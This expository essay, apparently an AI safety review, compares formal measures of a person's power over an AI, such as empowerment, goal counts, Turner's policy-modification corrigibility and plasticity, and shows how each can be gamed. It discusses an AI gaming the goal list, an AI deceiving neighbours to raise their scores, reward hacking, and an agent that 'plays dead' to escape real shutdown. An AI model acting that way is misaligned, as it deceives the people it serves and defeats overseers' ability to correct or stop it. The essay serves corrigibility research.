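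Suppose a switch gives a person the lamp setting she wants nine times out of ten and the other setting otherwise. Her individual power with ζ = 1 is log₂ 1.8, or 0.848 bits, and her empowerment is 0.531 bits. Without noise, the two measures are equal. For larger ζ, individual power is an upper bound on a version of empowerment that subtracts (ζ − 1) times the uncertainty that remains about the result once the action is known. The bound can fail if she makes mistakes. For example, if she presses a perfectly reliable switch at random, her individual power with ζ = 1 is 0 bits, but her empowerment is still 1 bit because empowerment does not depend on how she actually behaves.

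For choices over many steps, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove a bound in the other direction. If no course of events can satisfy two goals at once, the trajectory form of empowerment is at least as large as a certain increasing function of individual power. With the noisy switch, this lower bound is 0.531 bits, which equals her empowerment.

A person who can attain her goals must therefore have some influence over what happens, but a person with influence may still be unable to attain her goals. This is the best reason for including goals in the measure. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues calculate both quantities for their example of the assistant drawn to irrelevant details. The assistant can either let a person operate seven toggles that are irrelevant to all four of her possible goals, or let her attain whichever of the four she wants. Over three steps, her empowerment is 9 bits with the toggles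 and 3.70 bits when she can attain her goals. Her individual power is minus infinity with the toggles, because she can attain none of the four goals, and 2 bits when she can attain any of them.

### Dividing "bright" into three

Suppose rooms A and B have one goal per lamp setting, and γ is close enough to 1 to ignore. Suppose also that no goal is satisfied before the press, as in the paper's comparison with empowerment. Room A then gives the principal 1 bit, for off and bright, and room B gives her log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits, for off, dim and amber. Adding the dust to the list of states changes neither score, because no goal depends on it, so the reversal that affects empowerment and POWER does not occur.

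A different change brings it back. People want bright light for various reasons, so a modeller might replace "bright" with three goals: enough light to read by, enough light to sew by, and a room well lit for guests. Goals met by exactly the same set of states would count only once, but these three sets can differ. Daylight might also be enough to read by, a spotlight to sew by, and a chandelier to light the room for guests, although neither room has any of these. In room A, a bright lamp satisfies all three goals, so the principal can attain four goals there, counting "off", and has 2 bits. Room B still gives her 1.585 bits, so A now ranks higher, although its lamp still has only two settings.

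Room A's value changes because the neutrality axiom makes every goal on the list count equally, however similar it is to the others. The value would stay at 1 bit if each of the three new goals could instead have a third of the old goal's weight.

Requiring every state to belong to exactly one goal prevents such overlaps. Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, suggest that this might be a natural choice because, together with ζ = 2, it makes the scale symmetrical. A modeller who follows this rule can still divide "bright" by where the dust lies (on the table, on the shelf or elsewhere), which again gives room A four goals to B's three. If the goals specify the exact position of the dust for every lamp setting, the last of the seven axioms applies directly. The lamp and the dust in room A then act as two worlds that do not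 interact, so their 1 bit and 2 bits add up to 3 bits.

Splitting goals can also lower a score. Suppose moths live only in room B, where one settles on the lampshade after half of all presses. If the goals now specify both the lamp setting and whether a moth is on the shade, each of B's three lamp settings becomes two goals, and the principal can attain each with probability 1/2. With ζ = 2, the sum is 6 × 1/4 = 1.5, so B's score falls from 1.585 to 0.585 bits. Room A, which has no moths, keeps its 1 bit and now scores higher than B. With ζ = 1, B would keep its 1.585 bits, so the reversal comes from the preference for reliability.

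These reversals could affect who gets help. Heitzig and Potham want an AI to pay most attention to the people with the least power, so they combine individual scores into

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ · I)

where the sum runs over people and ξ controls the aversion to inequality. Suppose ξ is 1, one person lives in room A and another in room B, and the AI can make one more goal attainable for either of them. With one goal per lamp setting, helping the person in A lowers the sum by 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6, and helping the person in B lowers it by 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The AI therefore helps the person in A. Once somebody divides "bright" into three, helping her lowers the sum by only 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20, and the AI helps the person in B instead.

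### Making every state a goal

Heitzig and Potham recognise the difficulty. In an appendix they warn that having to specify the goals can distort the measure, or let somebody manipulate it, because some goals come in many more variations than others and some are much broader than others. They offer a way to avoid writing a separate list: make every state a goal. If the person's plan for reaching a distant state consists of heading for each state along the way, her power then follows from a simple recursion:

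2^I(s) = 1 + γ^ζ · Σ P(s′)^ζ · 2^I(s′)

P(s′) is the probability that she arrives at s′ next if she heads for it. The 1 stands for the present state, which she has already reached. Each possible next state adds its own total, reduced by discounting and by the chance that she fails to reach it. For a final state, the total is 1.

With γ close to 1 and only lamp settings on the list, room A totals 1 + 2 = 3 and room B totals 1 + 3 = 4, giving scores of 1.585 and 2 bits. Adding the dust raises A's total to 1 + 8 = 9 and its score to 3.17 bits, while B's score stays at 2 bits.

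| What counts as a goal | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Each lamp setting | 1 bit | 1.585 bits |
| Each lamp setting, with "bright" divided into three | 2 bits | 1.585 bits |
| Every state, listing the lamp only | 1.585 bits | 2 bits |
| Every state, listing lamp and dust | 3.17 bits | 2 bits |

The total again depends fully on the list of states. It now also depends on the number of routes to each state, because the recursion assumes that possible histories branch like a tree and counts a state once for each route that leads to it. If the principal in room A can walk round either side of a table before she reaches the switch, and the list records which side, the total rises from 3 to 7, because each side adds itself and its own two lamp settings.

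Heitzig and Potham anticipated this problem. In their 2025 paper, they decided against using single final states as goals, partly because the resulting set of goals "would not behave well under world model refinements". In the paper's experiment, however, they treated every open cell of a small grid world as a possible goal. A locked door kept a simulated human from the cell she wanted to reach. The robot did not know which cell that was, and learned by trial and error to increase her power. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of her way.

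This result shows that a robot can learn to be helpful without guessing what a person wants, but it is little help in deciding how to list goals. Unlocking the door let the person reach more cells and didn't cut her off from any she could already reach, so it would have scored higher on any list with at least one goal behind the door. A harder test would make the robot choose between a door to a large area and a door to a small area divided into many cells.

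### Where the list of goals might come from

Heitzig and Potham hope to obtain the goals from large language models, which are trained on a lot of text about what people want. They expect this to require mostly statistical data about human goals and no information about any particular person's goals. The list would then not depend on one modeller's choices, and it would probably leave out most positions of the dust. But under neutrality the score would still depend on how the model divides goals. For example, it could count wanting a bright lamp as one goal, or count wanting one for reading, for sewing and for entertaining guests as three.

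Weights would deal with this more directly. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI could form beliefs about a person's goals and replace the plain sum with an average, in which each goal counts in proportion to its probability p(g):

log₂ Σ p(g) · C(s, g)^ζ

If the probabilities of the three reasons for wanting a bright lamp add up to the old probability of "bright", dividing the goal no longer changes the score. Room A then ranks above room B exactly when a person is more likely to want a bright lamp than to want a dim or an amber one. Evidence about people, such as their choices between menus, can help show which is more likely. If every goal on the list were given equal probability instead, dividing a goal would change the score again.

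The drawback is that the measure depends less on counting a person's options and more on predicting what she wants. With ζ = 1, it becomes an average of attainable value over a distribution of goals, the kind of prior Oberman set out to avoid. As the AI becomes certain that she wants a bright lamp, a room where the lamp is stuck on bright comes to score as high as room A. Heitzig and Potham present this as a middle ground between an AI that purely empowers people and one that purely assists them. Somebody who values being able to change her mind will want an AI that leans strongly towards empowering her.

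One could also count the different behaviours that the goals call for. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues group goals together when a person would act in the same way for each of them, and use the groups to calculate how much an onlooker could learn about her goal by watching. In room A, reading, sewing and entertaining guests all call for the same press of the switch, so with "off" there are four goals but only two behaviours. If the four goals are equally likely, an onlooker learns 0.811 bits, less than the 1 bit when the goals are just "off" and "bright". Splitting "bright" into several goals therefore no longer creates an apparent gain. Goals that specify where the dust should lie still count separately, though, because they call for different presses. The amount an onlooker learns cannot replace a measure of power. If somebody rewired the switch so that each goal produced the result meant for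 another, the onlooker would learn just as much, although the person would never get what she wanted.

### When an AI maximises the count

The choice of goals matters more if an AI is trying to raise the score. Ruiz-Serra, Heitzig and colleagues warn that a robot maximising this kind of measure can game the choice of goal family, and they announce a companion paper on the problem and a possible repair. An AI able to influence the list of goals could raise the principal's score in room A by adding goals that require a bright lamp, which is easier than installing a dimmer. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find faults in their whole approach. They warn that "convenient" but inaccurate models could lead to "wishful thinking", both in the world model's level of detail and in the choice of goals.

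The paper also acknowledges that the AI might manipulate what people believe about one another. A person's capability depends on how she would act, which depends partly on what she expects from others. Suppose two neighbours would both attain more of their goals by sharing a workshop, but each expects the other to steal the tools. Even if both are right, an AI could raise both their scores by persuading each that the other is honest, provided that each behaves honestly once she trusts the other. The paper suggests adding a penalty for the gap between people's beliefs about others and how those others actually behave. It leaves open whether such effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they increase people's combined power.

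Non-obstruction would not forbid this deception either. It rules out manipulation that leaves the principal worse off for some goal in the set, but here both neighbours end up better off. The lie would count against the AI only if someone had included a goal such as "I know the truth about my neighbour" in the set.

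## Measuring power over policies instead of states

The deceived neighbours score higher because a count of attainable goals covers what they can get but not whether the AI takes direction from them. In 2020 Turner developed a measure of how far a person can change what an AI is disposed to do, and he published it in late 2021. It uses no list of goals and counts the policies a person can get the AI to adopt, regardless of what those policies do to the world.

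### Policies as inputs and outputs

In Turner's model, a human and an AI share a world and each follows a policy. At every step both act, the world moves to a new state, and a fixed rule gives each of them a policy for the next step. The rule takes into account the old policy, the state and both actions. It belongs to the environment, and it is what allows a person typing at a terminal to reprogram the AI. Writing H for the human's policy now and A for the AI's policy at a later step n, Turner defines "policy-modification corrigibility" as

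max over p(H) of I(H; A | present state, AI's present policy)

This score is a channel capacity, modelled on empowerment, with human policies as inputs and AI policies as outputs. The maximum covers only policies that are "cognitively accessible" to the human, roughly those she could think of and carry out. Without noise, the score is the logarithm of the number of different AI policies she can bring about.

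Suppose a robot jumps left whenever a person jumps left. Her actions determine its actions, so a channel between the two would have high capacity. But the robot follows the single rule "copy her" whatever she does, so its score is 0 bits.

This result depends on where the modeller draws the line between policy and state. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna, 2024) describes how to model a learning agent with a fixed policy by counting its memory as part of the state. A robot's owner might type instructions into its memory. If the memory is part of the policy, each instruction installs a new policy, so she may have many bits of power over the robot's policy. But if the memory is part of the state, the policy is always "do what the memory says", and she has none.

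Within a given model, obstacles lower the score, as they should. If the AI disables the person before she can reprogram it, her choice of policy makes no difference and the score is 0. If she can set only one bit of its policy per turn, she has at most 1 bit after one turn and 2 bits after two. If she has to pick one of four new policies, and a quarter of her attempts fail and leave the old policy in place, her score is 1.5 bits instead of 2. Manipulation can also lower the score, because a person who ends up installing the same policy whatever she had planned has no influence over the result.

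The measure does not depend on whether the influence benefits her. An AI that always adopted the opposite of what she specified would score as high as an obedient one. Turner acknowledges that an AI that killed her just before adopting the policy she had asked for would score just as high.

### Four tunes and a lamp

Suppose a person's power over a household robot is measured as log₂ of the number of policies they can install in it. Ruth's robot has four buttons, which set the tune it will play if her lamp turns green, but her lamp cannot turn green. Hugo's robot has two buttons, which set whether it lights his lamp at dusk each evening. Ruth scores 2 bits and Hugo scores 1, although only Hugo's choice ever changes what happens. If the modeller deletes "green" from the list of states, Ruth's four policies become one, her score falls to 0 and Hugo ranks higher.

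In *tailcalled comments on Formalizing Policy-Modification Corrigibility*, the pseudonymous commenter raises several objections, one of which is that an AI trained to maximise the score might favour panels like Ruth's. A far-reaching change of policy could stop the AI from looking for further ways to let people modify it, so it would begin by accepting changes to its behaviour in situations that never happen.

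Turner had seen a version of this problem and thought it would disappear if the person could install every possible policy, since steering her towards only some of them would then lower the score. If one robot has both panels, its owner can install 4 × 2 = 8 policies, which gives a score of 3 bits. Blocking either panel would lower that score. But if the robot had to lose one panel, it would give up the lamp, because that lowers the score by 1 bit, while losing the tunes lowers it by 2.

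Turner's policies assign an action to each state, so a longer list of states allows more policies. Policies based on observations have the same problem. Suppose a robot has two actions and can distinguish three observations, and its policy depends only on the present one. There are 2³ = 8 deterministic policies, so an owner who can install any of them has 3 bits of power. Splitting each observation in two, according to which side of the table a crumb is on, gives 2⁶ = 64 policies and 6 bits.

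Splitting each of the 3 observations into k parts raises the measure from 3 bits to 3k, whereas k places for the dust added only log₂ k bits to the empowerment of the principal in room A. The number of policies grows even faster if they can depend on the whole history. Over two steps there are 3 possible first observations and 9 possible pairs, so a policy consists of 12 binary choices, or 12 bits. Splitting each observation in two raises this to 6 + 36 = 42 bits.

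The measure counts only the policies that an owner can install. Hugo has two buttons, so his score is 1 bit however finely somebody describes what his robot sees. A finer description raises an owner's score only if she can make the robot respond to the extra detail, just as the dust in room A counted because the principal could steer it. Her score therefore excludes differences she cannot control, but it fully counts control over differences that nobody cares about.

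### Policies that act alike

One could treat two policies as the same if they act alike after every history that can occur. Ruth's four tunes then count as a single policy, and Hugo ranks above her whether or not green is on the list. Applying this rule requires knowing which histories can occur, and therefore a model of how the world changes and what the robot's sensors detect.

Which histories can occur also depends on the policy. A robot's policy might specify whether it opens the cellar or leaves it shut, and whether it turns left or right if it is inside. This gives four policies, but the two that leave the cellar shut always produce the same behaviour. An owner who can install any of the four therefore has three different behaviours to choose from, or log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits.

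*Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) offers a formal counterpart to this rule. It compares policies by the trajectories they produce and proves that, when the comparison keeps the whole trajectory, a distance of zero implies that the policies are equal. But the whole trajectory includes the crumb's position, and both positions occur, so the 64 policies still count as 64 different policies. Rare events also cause trouble, because a lamp that turns green once in a million years restores Ruth's 2 bits.

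### Policies with the same effects

As tailcalled also objected, a policy is "very far removed" from its effects, so learning which policy an AI has may not help much in predicting what it will do to anyone. This suggests treating policies with the same effects as one policy. The crumb then no longer matters, as long as it isn't on the list of effects.

That list serves the same purpose as the list of states. If we count the principal's policies in rooms A and B by their effects, we get her empowerment again, and adding the dust to the list reverses the ranking of the rooms, as before.

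In *Policy Information Capacity*, Furuta, Matsushima and colleagues (2021) describe a policy's effect with a single number, the total reward it collects in one run. They measure the mutual information between this reward and the policy's parameters. They wanted to know how hard a task is for a learning algorithm, and they considered a task easy if the choice of policy makes a large and predictable difference to the reward. To estimate the mutual information, they draw many sets of parameters at random, run each policy several times without training it, and sort the rewards into bins.

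This measure ranks the two robots as one would want. Suppose the reward is 1 if the lamp is lit in the evening and 0 otherwise, and each button is equally likely. Ruth then has 0 bits and Hugo has 1. Crumbs add nothing because they don't affect the reward. However, the measure requires a reward function and a probability distribution over policies. Its estimate also depends on the bins, because finer bins can raise it.

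### Distances between policies

Counting close policies as a single policy might avoid an all-or-nothing rule, but closeness does not sort policies into groups. One policy may be close to a second, and the second close to a third, while the first and third are far apart. A modeller could instead find the size of the largest set of policies that are all at least a distance r apart. She would have to choose r and how to measure distance.

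Some distances between policies compare their actions. *System Neural Diversity* (2023) compares actions at each observation, which requires a list of observations and a measure of how different two actions are, but no list of hidden states. The choice of list can affect the distance. In a grid-world example from *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (2023), one pair of policies acts differently in seven states, so their distance is √7, while another pair acts differently only in the initial state, so their distance is 1. Splitting the initial state into nine would raise the second distance to 3.

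*Wasserstein Formulation of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) weights each state by the time the agent spends there, which corrects part of this problem. The nine copies would share the weight of the original state, and Ruth's tunes would have no weight. But the weighted measure still counts only differences in actions, and a single different action can lead to very different states.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore compares occupancy measures, the shares of discounted time that Oberman also uses. The paper studies reward hacking, in which an AI does well on the reward its designers wrote down but badly on what they wanted. Its method penalises the AI for moving away from a "base" policy. In four realistic settings, including training language models on human feedback, penalising differences in occupancy prevented reward hacking better than penalising differences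 in actions.

The favoured distance, the χ² divergence, treats states only as labels. Suppose two policies keep the lamp bright all the time, but one pushes the crumb to the left of the table and the other to the right. If the states we compare include only the lamp, the distance between the policies is 0. If they also include the crumb, the distance is infinite, because one policy visits states that the other never does.

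A later test illustrates how little a distance reveals about the value of a change. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) compares three policies in each of four small grid worlds: a safe one, one trained on the flawed reward, and one trained on the true reward. Let J be a policy's total under the flawed reward, D its distance from the safe policy, and λ the weight of the penalty. The penalty selects the good policy only if

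J(good) − λ · D(good) > J(safe)

J(good) − λ · D(good) > J(hacking) − λ · D(hacking)

In many cases no positive λ satisfied both conditions. A penalty heavy enough to rule out the hack also ruled out the improvement.

Another approach is to define distances between states. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times how far it moves. *How does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) applies it to occupancy measures, using the distance between states plus the distance between actions as the distance moved. If the state with a crumb on the left is close to the state with the crumb on the right, the two crumb-pushing policies are also close, and dividing the table more finely barely changes the result. This improves on counting labels, but someone has to specify how far apart any two states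 are, including how a moved crumb compares with a dimmer lamp.

### A distance built from rewards

Gunter and colleagues use a distance between states that nobody has to fill in by hand. They ask whether an AI that accepts shutdown in one setting will still accept it in a similar one, so they compare whole decision processes and the states within them. They do not define a distance between policies. For their first result they use a bisimulation metric, which satisfies

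d(s, s′) = max over a of [c · |R(s, a) − R(s′, a)| + (1 − c) · W(a)]

Here c is a weight between 0 and 1, and W(a) is the Wasserstein distance, calculated with d itself, between the distributions of next states that follow action a in s and in s′. Two states are close if they give similar rewards and lead to states that are close.

With this distance, the reward function determines which differences between states count. Suppose a lamp's brightness and a crumb's position never change, and the reward is 1 if the lamp is bright and 0 if it is off. For a bright state and an off state, the formula becomes d = c + (1 − c) · d, so d = 1. Two bright states that differ only in the crumb's position are at distance 0, so splitting "bright" by that position has no effect. If the reward adds 0.01 when the crumb is on the left, a bright state with the crumb there is at distance 0.01 from one with the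 crumb elsewhere. If the reward is the same in every state, all distances are 0, even between bright and off.

States that are close together can still differ in important ways. Gunter and colleagues describe an agent that "plays dead" by entering a state that closely resembles shutdown but that it can leave with a tiny probability at each step. Replacing real shutdown with such a state changes the decision process only slightly, yet no nearly optimal policy then ever shuts down. Their theorem therefore requires a gap between the true shutdown states and all others. Counting close policies as one could merge "shut down" with "play dead" and hide a choice that the AI's owner would badly want to control.

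Gunter and colleagues' second result concerns language models and needs no reward function. Each state consists of an embedding, the list of numbers the model uses internally to represent its input, and facts unavailable to the model. They assume that the model's output changes at a limited rate as the embedding moves, so the states need positions in a space. The resulting distance between settings sums changes over all the listed states. If a modeller split every state in two and both copies moved together, the part due to positions would quadruple and the part due to transition probabilities would double. Gunter and colleagues leave to future work a more direct comparison of models, using the KL divergence between a language model and its fine-tuned version.

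### Holding the person's wish fixed

Two further objections from tailcalled concern the human's policies. In the first, a person is locked in a box with a computer that gives full control over the AI to anyone who enters the password. One of her possible policies is to type the right password, so the measure assigns her enormous influence even if she doesn't know the password, unless "cognitively accessible" excludes that policy. This resembles Turner's own lottery example, and tailcalled doubts that it is easy to say which policies are reasonable. The second objection is that the AI could satisfy the measure by responding only to things nobody would do, such as entering a torture chamber.

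Turner replied that he was describing one "shard" of corrigibility, not proposing a solution to it, and promised to edit the post to make this clear. That answers the objections about what an AI would do if it maximised the score. The locked box objection is harder to dismiss, because a person who doesn't know the password lacks the power to open it whether or not an AI is maximising the score.

The alternative that tailcalled prefers, set out in *Stop button*, rewards an AI for a causal link between what people want and what happens:

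utility = B(if somebody tries to press the button) + V(if nobody tries)

B measures whether the button gets pressed and the AI shuts down, and V is whatever task the AI had before. The AI calculates both terms in a model of the world in which the person's wish is set by hand. The AI gains nothing by changing her mind, because the model resets her wish whatever the AI does.

The definitions of B and V still have to specify which effects count. In one of tailcalled's scenarios, the AI stops when somebody presses the button, but the drones it has already sent out go on to kill everyone. Both terms are high in this scenario because B covers the button and the AI but not the drones.

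The approach also has trouble with choices that are richer than stopping or continuing. *Information bottleneck for counterfactual corrigibility* gives the example of an AI that orders food for a meetup. In training, each episode sets a preference for pizza, chili or a stir fry, and people express it independently of the AI's actions. In real use, they complain just after the AI suggests a dish they dislike. If this happens often enough, the AI can infer that its suggestions cause the complaints. It then has no reason to treat them as evidence of the fixed preference it learned to serve. A stop button can avoid this problem because the AI shuts down at the first sign that someone wants it to. tailcalled expects the approach to get exponentially worse with continuous control or choices of several bits.

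## Measuring power at the principal's actions and observations

Grouping policies by their effects and writing down what a stop button should achieve both require someone to decide which effects on the world matter. One way to avoid that decision is to count only the effects that reach the principal's senses. The modeller then describes an interface, made up of the actions the principal can take and the observations she can receive, and doesn't have to list what is in the world behind it.

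Klyubin and colleagues argue for this with the example of turning a page. Turning it with the left hand has the same result as turning it with the right if only the visible page counts, but a different result if the sight and feel of the moving hand count too. They settle this by defining what an agent does "solely in terms of what it perceives". They also imagine a neurosurgeon who notices that a patient can make a particular neuron fire. If the patient never perceives the firing, even indirectly, she will never know that she has this control. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) justify leaving such control out of the score on the grounds that an agent can't reproduce an effect unless it can sense its own influence.

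Measuring power at the principal's actions and observations has the advantage of leaving hidden states out of the calculation. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) defines an environment as a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation, based on all the actions and observations so far. Two models that give the same probabilities therefore produce the same score, however many states each lists. If the principal can't see the dust in room A, her score is the same whether a modeller lists four positions for it or four million.

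### From fixed plans to feedback

The original definition by Klyubin and colleagues fixes all n actions in advance, and the output of its channel is the sensor reading after the last one:

max over p(a₁…aₙ) of I(A₁…Aₙ; Oₙ)

If the sensor registers the complete state of the world, this is the same as measuring empowerment over states. One can also replace the final reading with the whole sequence of readings.

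If we measure power using only plans fixed in advance, we underestimate the power of a principal who can observe before she acts. For example, a room has two switches, only one of which works on any given day, and a sign that shows which one. The principal first reads the sign, then presses one of the switches to "on" or "off". The working switch sets the lamp as she chooses, while the other leaves it on or off at random. If she must choose her press before she sees the sign, and only her final observation of the lamp counts as the result, her power is 0.189 bits. If the sign also counts as part of the result, an onlooker can tell which presses worked, and her power rises to 0.5 bits. If she can also use the sign to choose her switch, she always gets the lamp setting she wants, and her power is 1 bit.

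Capdepuy (2010), in *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours*, extended the framework to agents that react in this way. Ordinary mutual information no longer works for them, because it has no direction. Suppose a fair coin toss decides each day whether it rains, and a woman carries an umbrella on Sunday exactly if it rained on Saturday. Her actions and the weather share 1 bit of information, although she has no influence on the weather. Capdepuy therefore used directed information, a quantity that the information theorist James Massey had introduced in 1990:

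I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

The sum runs over the steps i from 1 to n, and at each step the action comes before the observation. Each term is the number of bits that the actions so far add to a prediction of the next observation, Oᵢ, given all the earlier observations.

The list of actions stops at Aᵢ because later actions may be responses to Oᵢ. This keeps Sunday's umbrella from counting as an influence on Saturday's rain. Conditioning on earlier observations prevents double counting. If one press turns a lamp on for good, the observation just after the press contributes 1 bit, and all later observations contribute 0 because they only repeat it. For the woman with the umbrella, both terms are 0, so her directed information is 0. Empowerment with feedback is the maximum of I(A → O) over the rules the agent might use to choose its actions.

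The switch that gives the wrong setting one time in ten needs only a single term. If the principal chooses each position half the time, she observes each result half the time, so an onlooker who doesn't know her choice is uncertain by 1 bit. Once the onlooker knows her choice, the remaining uncertainty is

−0.1 · log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 · log₂ 0.9 = 0.469 bits

The difference is 0.531 bits. No other mixture of presses does better, so this is the capacity. It is the same whether the switch fails one time in ten or her eyes do, because it depends only on how her choice affects what she sees. Better glasses could raise her score as much as a better switch. Salge and colleagues describe empowerment as a measure of both an agent's control and its ability to sense that control.

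Five such presses, each followed by an observation, give 5 × 0.531 = 2.655 bits of directed information. The original formula would give only 0.531, because the final observation depends only on the final press. Abel and colleagues say that their definition reduces to the original one for agents with fixed plans. But their proof uses every observation, so it recovers the variant that uses the whole sequence of observations.

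Their main addition is a choice of time windows. Directed information compares two sequences of equal length that both start at the beginning. Somebody might instead want to know how far a person's actions this week can affect what she observes next year. For actions from step a to step b and observations from step c to step d, they define

I(A_a…A_b → O_c…O_d) = Σ I(A_a…A_min(b,i); Oᵢ | A₁…A_(a−1), O₁…Oᵢ₋₁)

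where i runs from the later of a and c up to d. Each term now also takes as given everything the agent did before the window opened. If a decision last year fixed both this week's action and next year's observation, this week's action gets no credit. A long window can also be split into shorter ones whose scores add up to the same total.

The modeller also chooses the set of rules over which to take the maximum. The set may contain every conceivable way of acting, or only those that a person's body, memory and computing power allow. Turner's restriction to "cognitively accessible" policies is an example of such a choice. If the set contains only the rule she actually follows, the result is the influence she actually exerts. Someone who always presses "bright" exerts 0 bits, although she could exert 1.

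### Influence in the other direction

The umbrella owner doesn't affect the weather, but the weather affects her. Massey's directed information obeys a conservation law, which Abel and colleagues extend to arbitrary windows. For sequences that start at the beginning, it is

I(A; O) = I(A → O) + I(O → A)

The last term counts only observations that came before the action. So all the information that actions and observations share is influence in one direction or the other. In the umbrella example, the equation is 1 = 0 + 1.

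Abel and his co-authors call the influence of observations on actions the agent's plasticity. The word comes from neuroscience and machine learning, where it means the capacity to keep adapting to experience. An agent that always does the same thing has no plasticity, and neither does one that follows a fixed schedule regardless of what it observes.

An agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. The proof is to swap actions and observations. The agent is a rule that turns histories into actions, and the environment is a rule that turns histories into observations, so the swap turns each into the other and the formula for one quantity into the formula for the other. In poker, for example, Alice's bets are Bob's observations. A larger pile of chips gives Alice more possible bets, and therefore more ways to influence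 what Bob does.

The identity follows almost directly from the definitions, so it gives no new evidence about people, but it is still useful. If the environment is an adviser like Oberman's, the adviser's influence over what the principal does equals her plasticity towards the adviser, so one calculation gives both. That number can't distinguish good reasons from manipulation, because either can change what she does.

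Abel and colleagues also prove that one agent cannot have the maximum of both quantities over the same windows:

empowerment + plasticity ≤ min(n_O · log₂|O|, n_A · log₂|A|)

Here |O| and |A| are the numbers of possible observations and actions, and n_O and n_A are how many of each the windows contain. The formula printed in the paper counts one step too few in each window. For a single press of a light switch, it would put the limit at 0 bits, although a working switch gives 1 bit.

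They illustrate the trade-off with a mouse in a corridor of rooms numbered from 0 to n. Each room has a light and a lever. In room i, pulling the lever controls the light with probability i/n, and otherwise a coin toss decides. The mouse has no control in room 0 and receives the most information from outside there, while in room n it controls the light completely and learns nothing from it.

A person can be responsive without being weak. In the room with two switches, the principal chooses her switch by reading the sign, which is 1 bit of plasticity, and her press sets the lamp, which is 1 bit of empowerment. Her total of 2 bits is the limit for two observations with two possible values each. Her control depends on her response to the sign, so if she ignored it, her plasticity would fall to 0 and her empowerment to at most 0.5 bits.

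Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, provide a way of finding the behaviour with the most plasticity. A Bellman equation breaks a long-run total into what the agent gains at the next step and the discounted total from there onwards. Theirs is

V(s, a) = max over π of E[log(π(a′ | s, a, s′) / q(a′ | s, a)) + γ · V(s′, a′)]

The agent took action a in state s and reached state s′. The policy π gives the probability of its next action a′, and q is the probability of that same action averaged over all the states the agent might have reached. The logarithm is large when the new state makes a difference to what the agent does next. The paper proves that applying the equation repeatedly converges to a single solution, and that searching deterministic policies is enough to find it.

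In their smallest test, with two states and two actions, the resulting policy had about 0.92 bits of plasticity and 0 bits of empowerment. Empowerment was zero even though the agent had options, because its policy was deterministic. Anyone who knew the states so far could predict each action, so the action added no information about what came next. In a larger grid, the agent could cross one bridge to a room where its moves worked reliably or another to a room where every move led to a random place, and it chose the random room. An AI that maximised a person's plasticity might likewise surround her with noise for her to react to.

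Lucas and Precup present this as preliminary work. They acknowledge that their equation differs from the directed-information definition, since policies with the same value can differ in total plasticity. The equation also uses known states instead of observations, so it again requires a list of states. If that list includes randomly moving dust, the agent can gain plasticity by reacting to the dust.

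### The two rooms with a dust detector

In rooms A and B the principal presses once and then looks. If she can see only the lamp, she has 1 bit in A and 1.585 bits in B however a modeller describes the dust, so the change that reversed the ranking under empowerment over states has no effect here.

Changing what she can see does have an effect. If a detector shows her where the dust has settled, room A offers her eight distinguishable results, or 3 bits, and overtakes B. Without the detector, if she has poor colour vision and can't tell dim from amber, B offers only two distinguishable results and ties with A.

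| What she can observe | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Every lamp setting | 1 bit | 1.585 bits |
| The lamp, with dim and amber looking alike | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Every lamp setting and the dust | 3 bits | 1.585 bits |

Coarse-graining and refining the list of states produced these same numbers, but here they change for a different reason. A detector is a physical object, and having one lets her do something new, such as leave herself a message in the dust. An eye test can also establish whether she can tell dim from amber. The numbers therefore depend partly on things one can investigate, and less on how the states are described.

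This measure is also bounded, because a person's senses have finite resolution. If a dimmer has 100 settings but she can distinguish only ten levels of brightness, she has 3.32 bits of empowerment instead of 6.64. Room A's empowerment over states, by contrast, grew without bound as the modeller distinguished more places for the dust.

Merging observations can never raise her score if she herself loses the ability to tell them apart. Abel and colleagues state more broadly that a coarser record of the observations never shows more influence than a finer one, but that isn't true when the person still reacts to what the record leaves out. Suppose it rains on both days of a weekend or on neither, with equal probability, and again she carries an umbrella on Sunday exactly if it rained on Saturday. The full record shows 0 bits of influence. A record without Saturday's weather shows 1 bit, because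 whether she carries an umbrella on Sunday perfectly predicts whether it rains that day. An assistant that sees less than the person it watches could therefore credit her with power over the weather.

### Where a person ends

An interface requires a boundary between the person and her surroundings. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no such boundary is simply given. By agency they mean a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and they claim that whether a system has it depends on four choices, which together they call a reference frame:

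- where to draw the boundary around the system
- which causal variables to use in deciding whether its actions originate inside it
- what counts as meaningfully pursuing a goal, given that even a broken thermostat might have the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees
- which changes in its behaviour count as adaptation

The boundary between an agent and its surroundings matters most for measuring power. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which may be part of her or part of her surroundings, depending on what she is doing with it. The boundary of a learning program is no clearer. It may enclose a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the choice can change which policy is optimal.

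The paper's argument is philosophical, and it leaves a formal definition of reference frames and a proof for later work. It does not settle how to choose a frame, but it suggests, as one possible principle, preferring the frame that best predicts or explains what happens.

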